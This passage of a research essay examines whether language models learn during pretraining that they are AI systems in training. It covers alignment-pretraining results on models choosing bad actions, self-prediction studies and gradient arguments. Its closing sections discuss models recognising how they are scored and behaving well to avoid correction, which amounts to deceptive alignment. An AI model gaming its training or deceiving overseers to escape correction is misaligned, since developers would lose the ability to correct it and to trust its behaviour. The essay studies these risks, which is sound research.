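| Text about AI in the corpus | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios kept aside |
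|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the second set is the most striking result. No synthetic document dealt with those scenarios, so the model had learned something general about how AIs behave. The documents about bad behaviour had no such general effect, perhaps because the ordinary corpus already contained many stories about dangerous machines.

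But the prompts told the models that they were AI assistants. As with the invented chatbots, a network could respond by predicting what such a character would do, so the experiment did not test whether it could recognize, without being told, that it was an AI assistant itself.

The effects outlasted post-training. After identical fine-tuning and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the ordinary corpus still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about AIs behaving well. This fits the account in which a model reads about AI during pretraining and later learns that it is one. However, the model with extra documents about bad behaviour also did better after post-training than the model with the ordinary corpus, whereas a simple version of that account would predict that it did worst. The researchers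 suggest that clearly representing bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress.

The filtered model also provides some evidence on whether text about AI helps with prediction in general. After post-training, it averaged 0.48 on seven tests of general ability, compared with 0.49 for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Removing most of what a model could learn about AI therefore did little harm to performance on other subjects, but these scores are much too coarse to show the tiny improvements in prediction at issue. A better measure would be the two base models' loss on the same held-out pages about subjects such as football and cooking, where any benefit from the missing documents would have to come from knowledge that isn't on the page.

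### Models trained on old text

A network trained only on old books and newspapers cannot have read a description of a language model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest such model they knew of, talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same design and amount of computation. On their model page, talkie-lm, they offer the twin for controlled comparisons.

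Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two on self-knowledge, so the evidence is anecdotal. In one exchange posted online, a user asked Talkie to describe itself "in human terms", and it replied that it was an unmarried man, born in Virginia in 1856, who had studied law at Princeton but never practised. Because the wording encouraged it to answer as a human character, a modern model might have given a similar answer.

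The reply also came from the chat version, which modern models influenced during post-training. Levine and colleagues began its post-training with questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books. They then trained it to give answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and finally trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They say this feedback inevitably made its behaviour less true to its period. After reinforcement learning, an earlier, smaller version wrote in lists, like a modern web article. If the chat version did describe itself as a machine, the idea might have come from post-training rather than pretraining.

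Even the base model was trained on some later text that the filter for anachronisms missed, and Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Anyone testing the model for self-knowledge would first have to establish that the filter had not also missed later writing about computers.

Talkie would be most useful for studying signals that do not depend on descriptions of AI. If its activity showed when it was about to fail to recall a fact, as the activity of Gemma and the larger Pythia models does, reading about language models could not be the cause. Its twin is a poor comparison for measuring what text about AI contributes, because the two corpora differ in almost everything, including the many errors that scanning software introduced into the old books. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Alignment Pretraining* are much better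 matched.

Other models trained on old text could serve as checks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion weights and a cut-off of 1913, and compares it with several others, including GPT-1900 and TimeCapsuleLLM, whose text ends in 1875. It also reports the loss of base and chat versions in bits per byte. On text from before its cut-off, Talkie's base model had a loss of 1.138 and its chat version 1.320, a difference of about 0.13 nats per byte. One fine-tuned version of TypewriterLM had a slightly lower loss than its base model, and another had a much higher one.

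Fine-tuning can thus change a model's loss by far more than any of the proposed benefits of self-knowledge. Assistants can say what they are, but these figures suggest that comparing how well they and their base models predict text would not reveal a benefit from self-knowledge, because the other effects of fine-tuning would obscure it.

### What deployed models know about themselves

Post-training clearly teaches models to say that they are AI assistants, but it is less clear whether they know anything else about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking models to predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations and a dozen model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

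One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, in each of several school and university subjects, and compared those rates with the model's own estimates. Llama-3.3-70B estimated 0% for every subject, which was wrong and gave no indication of where it was most likely to give in.

Each method's score is the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

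| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own estimate, from a general description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own estimate, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its estimate for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

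Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and other models' self-descriptions fitted it at least as well as its own. The three leading models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave but no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

Part of the reason could be that there was little distinctive to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this from the correlation r between a model's behaviour and the average of the other models, and from c, the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. The share of a model's variation that is its own is then about

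1 − (r/c)²

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share would be 0.56. The actual share was about 0.04 for general ability, where models find the same subjects hard, but as high as 0.97 for evaluations of whether an agent breaks the policies it is supposed to follow.

On the two policy evaluations, models predicted their own behaviour better (correlations of 0.11 and 0.22) than that of AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But other models' estimates for themselves predicted the target model about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21). This suggests that asking about "you" produced more useful answers without drawing on knowledge of the particular model.

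The one consistent effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

These results are compatible with models having broad self-locating knowledge. A model that knows only "I am an AI assistant", and applies what it has read about AI assistants, would give the generic answers that Blandfort and Pawar found. The models seem to lack knowledge of how they differ from other AI assistants. In the 2024 experiments that Asvin G. and Lindsey cite, models predicted their own behavior better than other models could, but only after researchers had trained them for the task.

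Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned a model on records of its own behaviour. This improved its predictions of that behaviour, but the improvement carried over poorly to other behaviours. The fine-tuning also changed the behaviour itself, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before. A network in pretraining would have the same problem, since its weights change at every step.

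## Whether the knowledge could be built in small steps that each lower the loss

Because training changes a network in small steps, a complete piece of self-knowledge could lower the loss and still never develop, if the half-finished versions that lead to it do not help. To use a fact about its own making, a network has to

1. store facts about how people make language models and their corpora;
2. recall them on a page that does not mention them;
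3. join facts from separate documents, such as a corpus's name and its cut-off date;
4. recognise that the text it is reading fits the description;
5. apply the description to its own predictions.

### From one subject to every page

*Early situational awareness and its implications, a story* describes how such a chain could start small and grow. At first, the model recalls a description of deduplication only when the text is about deduplication, just as it recalls facts about whales when reading a page about whales. When such a text repeats an earlier one up to the limit deduplication allows, the model follows the rule and its loss falls.

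Similar cases keep occurring, so the model checks for repeats more and more often, until it does so on every subject. Pfau suggests that training might rewire the network to retrieve this information on every page. Once the network does this, it can more easily learn other uses of facts about training, such as using the presence of duplicates to tell training from deployment. To test this last claim, Pfau proposes training models for one kind of situational awareness and measuring how the transfer to a second kind changes with scale.

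The network has very few examples from which to learn the first stage. The earlier assumptions gave 50 million near misses in a corpus of ten trillion tokens. If one page in 100,000 discusses deduplication, only about 500 of those near misses fall on such a page. Nearly all the others push the network directly towards a check that ignores the subject and involves no description.

A commenter on the story made the same objection, that learning to avoid duplicates directly seems easier. But the commenter allowed that if a document about the dataset makes a long series of useful statements, the network might come to rely on its other statements before seeing them confirmed. That would be an advantage of descriptions over examples, and experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues on reliable sources suggest that networks can learn to do something like this. However, the document would have to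 contain many useful rules, and deduplication is only one.

The commenter also listed what the network would have to do to make a prediction. It must bring up the rule, work out what the rule implies, represent the current text in a form it can compare with those implications, and have enough layers left to act on the result. Pfau replied that GPT-3.5 already had the last two abilities, because it needed them to turn a tweet into a haiku on request, but was unsure whether it could work out the implications. The haiku is weak support because the user supplies both the instruction and the tweet, and GPT-3.5 had been post-trained to follow instructions, whereas the model in the story has to find its instruction in its own weights.

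### Why a chain stalls

Suppose a fact about the corpus would lower the loss by 1 nat at one token in 100,000, and using it takes three steps: recalling the fact, combining it with another fact, and recognising that it applies. If each step succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. The average reduction in loss then falls from 0.00001 nats per token to 0.00000064.

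If the three steps succeed at rates a, b and c, and the full saving is G, then the actual saving is Gabc. Its gradient with respect to a, the success rate for recall, is Gbc. When the other two steps each work 40% of the time, this gradient is 16% of what it would be if they always worked. When they each work 1% of the time, it is 0.01%, and if either never works, it is zero. DavidW's argument about awareness and long-term goals has the same form.

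A step can improve from the start if it also helps predict other text. If better recall lowers the loss by an extra ha on pages unrelated to the corpus, the gradient for recall becomes h + Gbc, so recall improves even while b and c are close to zero. As it improves, the gradients for b and c grow.

Mistakes can reverse the gradient. If every failed attempt led to a wrong adjustment that raised the loss by 0.07 nats, the failures would raise the loss slightly more than the successes lowered it, and training would weaken the habit. Most failures would probably be harmless, since a network that recalls nothing would make no adjustment. The steps also may not be independent. If the same easy cases succeed at every step, all the steps could succeed together as much as 40% of the time.

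Theorists have studied the same contrast in simpler problems. Let each input be +1 or −1, and compare two functions:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃  and  x₁x₂x₃

In the first, a network can find x₁, then x₁x₂, then the full product, improving its predictions at each step. In the second, no two inputs help predict the output without the third, so partial progress doesn't improve predictions. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved in *The staircase property* (2021) that a gradient-based method can learn functions of the first type in polynomial time by combining simple features into more complex ones.

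*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) estimates how much a missing intermediate stage slows learning. A network that has to find k relevant inputs at once, out of d, needs about d^(k−1) training steps, or about d when k is 1. With 1,000 inputs, it needs roughly a thousand steps to find one or two, a million for three and a billion for four, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. One missing stage may therefore add little training time, but two or three can make learning impractical. A language model's abilities are not inputs on a list, so these figures do not apply to them, though the reason for the delay probably does.

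Models do seem to learn simple skills in steps during pretraining. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the composite reached a fixed accuracy no earlier than either of its parts. It came before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. Models also learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

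This is weaker support for stepwise building than it looks. A task that needs two skills will tend to pass an accuracy threshold later than either skill alone, even if learning the skills doesn't help the model learn to combine them. If the model gets each skill right 80% of the time, independently, it gets both right only 64% of the time. The skills in these tasks, such as writing in capitals, also help predict much ordinary text.

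### Storing and recalling

Storing facts about language models lowers the loss even without the other steps, because the corpus contains pages about them. If one token in a thousand came from such pages and the stored facts lowered the loss on each of those tokens by 0.1 nats, the average loss would fall by 0.0001 nats, about nine times the gain from the deduplication rule with a limit of 2,000 tokens. The commenter on Pfau's story pointed out that a network needs to store the rule in a form it can use as well as quote. Pfau expected this to happen by default, reasoning that networks compress text that recurs in the corpus while preserving its meaning.

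Recalling facts without a prompt also helps on its own as a general skill. Writers often leave out facts they expect readers to know, and a network that recalls them predicts the next word better. But the benefit comes from recalling facts related to the page. Recalling the rules of corpus D on a page about football does not lower the loss until the network can also use them there, and it takes up capacity that could be used to predict the football text. The tests with invented chatbots do not settle whether networks would recall the rules on such a page, because those prompts named the chatbot or its maker.

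### Joining

Learning two facts separately does little to teach a network to join them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network from scratch on single facts and on two-step questions that used some of those facts. The network learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact was among those used in the two-step training questions. Otherwise it failed however long it trained, even though it had learned both facts.

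Their explanation is that training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look anything up. When the network recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate person or place, and the upper layers then have to look up something about it. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers share weights and ran them twice, the network could join facts from either group.

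Training on ordinary prediction can even hinder a network from learning to join facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks on every word of sentences with the form "Ann's mother's birthplace is Leeds". After "Ann's mother's", the network is trained to predict "birthplace", but to join the facts it must work out who the mother is. One network design computed both at the same point, and it never learned to join facts about people who were not in the two-step training sentences. When Zhang and Chen removed the target "birthplace" from the loss, this design's average peak accuracy on questions about those people rose from zero to 93%, though accuracy later fell.

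The data described two separate worlds. The networks were trained on all the single facts from both worlds but on two-step sentences from only one, then tested on two-step sentences from the other. A standard eight-layer network never got more than 1.2% right. A specially designed network that passed the intermediate answer, as a word, to a second round of processing reached an average peak of 78% when trained on every token, then fell to 49%. As its accuracy fell, it still recalled all the single facts and usually found the intermediate answer, so the loss came in the second step. When trained on the final answers alone, the same design ended at 99%.

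These were small networks in artificial worlds. Large models do join facts learned in pretraining, as Greenblatt's scores show, but they lose accuracy quickly as the chains get longer. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked open models questions that combined real facts, each of which the model could answer separately, and did not let them write out their reasoning. Three large models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-fact questions and at most 12% of four-fact questions. A four-fact question has three joins, so if each join had succeeded 64% of the time, the best model would have answered 26% correctly. Accuracy fell faster than in the invented example, where the steps were independent.

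Joining facts therefore lowers the loss where the corpus contains text that depends on the combination. Plenty of text depends on who somebody's mother is and where she was born, but very little depends on which corpus a page belongs to and what that corpus leaves out.

### Recognising and applying

Recognising the kind of text is among the most useful things a predictor can learn, because it improves predictions of vocabulary, layout and length on almost every page. The experiments with source labels showed that networks learn to infer a text's source from its first few words. But connecting the source to a stored name such as "corpus D" helps only if the network associates facts with that name that it has not already learned from the source's pages.

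In Pfau's example, recognition even points the wrong way, because noticing a repeated passage mostly teaches the network to keep copying it.

Applying a stored description also lowers the loss in familiar cases. A network trained on a page that says a town's buses are green can predict "green" on another page about the town. For a description of the corpus, this step lowers the loss only if recall and recognition have already worked. The general skills in the chain can therefore develop because they help elsewhere, but this doesn't explain why the network would use them on facts about the corpus. In the best case for gradual growth, a large enough network might need only a small change to start using them this way, but that change would still have to lower the loss more than learning from the pages directly would.

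### Whether "this is about me" adds anything

Suppose the network recalls that Wikipedia pages in corpus D stop in March 2023, recognises such a page, and lowers the probability of later events. If it also represents itself as the model in training on D, none of those probabilities changes. The loss falls by Gabc with or without this self-representation, so the gradient towards it is zero even when every other step is perfect. Improving the other steps can restart learning in a stalled chain, but it doesn't help here because the self-representation has no effect on the predictions.

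The objection doesn't apply to facts about the individual network, such as whether it can recall a footballer's birthplace. But a network can use such facts without having any description of itself.

A finished chat model can have an internal signal for its own role without recognising text in that role as its own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models by putting the same text into a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message or the developer's instructions. In 13 of the models, internal activity clearly distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. Only 7 of those 13 recognised the message as their own when asked who had written it, and none of the other 12 did.

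Models appear to recognize a message as their own by an internal difference between assistant and user messages. Li and colleagues edited a few directions in each layer of six models so that an assistant's message looked internally like a user's. The models then claimed the message as their own at most 7% of the time, compared with 77% before editing in Qwen3.8-27B. However, the chat format supplied the role and the model had not necessarily written the text, so the experiment tests whether a model can read a label attached to its turn. A base model's training text has no such label for the network itself.

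One reply to the objection is that the last step needs no gradient because it arises through generalisation. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that better logical reasoning leads to situational awareness, and gives this example: systems trained with RLHF produce outputs that fit people's preferences; I consistently produce such outputs; so I was likely trained with RLHF. The paper labels this modus ponens, but it infers a possible cause from an effect, so it is at best a reasonable guess. The second premise also contains "I", which is the part that needs explaining. And if self-recognition followed from reasoning ability, we would expect better reasoners to show more of it, but Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between self-recognition and scores on graduate-level science questions (0.07 across 16 models).

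*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of each answer was an arbitrary label. The model then predicted its labels better than before when asked "What will my first word likely be?", although no training example had asked this. However, it had learned to associate each question with a label, and the test allowed only the 50 labels as answers. It might have given the same label if asked for another speaker's first word, or for something unrelated to first words.

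Knowledge that develops as a by-product may also disappear with further training. In Zhang and Chen's experiment, no training sentence in the second world required joining facts. The ability developed there anyway in the special design, but further training on the same text removed much of it. Self-knowledge that did not lower the loss would be no better protected.

The other reply is that post-training rewards the last step. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that post-training usually trains a model only on the assistant's turns, which separates that speaker from all the others the model can imitate. It also often scores answers to questions such as "Can you open this link?", where the model has to apply a description of language models to the speaker. In earlier comparisons of checkpoints, first-person AI statements and lower entropy on the model's own text both appeared at supervised fine-tuning,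 which fits this account.

Once a model has the parts of an ability, connecting them can take only a small change. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that training a single added vector raised a post-trained model's detection of injected concepts by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, without increasing false alarms. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with a false alarm rate of 7.3%. Post-training can evidently create an ability and then suppress much of it.

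### When a model would first know that it is in training

If the last step lowers prediction loss, a model would learn it during pretraining, probably late, because the other steps have to work first. The model would enter post-training already able to work out what its developers were doing, and training would have maintained that knowledge. If the step is instead a by-product of the others and doesn't lower loss itself, its timing is much harder to predict. It could appear at any point after the other steps work, appear at different points in two runs on the same corpus, or disappear and return, so a developer would need to test many checkpoints.

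If only post-training rewards a model for knowing that it is a trained model, a base model may know a great deal about training without knowing that any of it applies to itself. It could then learn that it does from a small number of fine-tuning examples. The present evidence favours this account, though most of that evidence comes from small or medium-sized open models.

First-person statements are a poor way to tell when a model gained this knowledge. Šekrst argues that such a statement is evidence about a model's state only if "I" refers to that model and the state helped cause the statement. Šekrst found no model in the study that met both conditions. Preference training, for example, suppressed claims to feelings and consciousness, which could happen without changing what the model knew.

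Knowing "I am a language model" is also not enough for a model to know "I am in training now", because the first is just as true in deployment. Being in training doesn't vary between the scored examples in post-training, just as being in the corpus doesn't vary between documents in pretraining. How the developers will score the answer does vary from task to task, and reinforcement learning can reward a model for working that out. A model might therefore learn to recognise kinds of scoring before it has any general idea of being in training, and it would not need to know which company was training it or on which server.

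None of this gives a model goals of its own. A model that behaved well to avoid correction would need goals beyond the current task, and would have to expect that scoring well now would serve them. Pfau thinks a continuous path of small weight changes could plausibly connect harmless forms of awareness to deceptive ones, but the deduplication story explains only how the harmless forms could arise.

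The order in which awareness and goals develop still matters. DavidW argues that deception gives no push towards long-term goals while a model has no awareness. If pretraining had already built awareness because it lowered the loss, any slight lengthening of the model's goals could then improve its score. If awareness came only after developers had settled the model's goals, there would have been no such push while those goals were forming.
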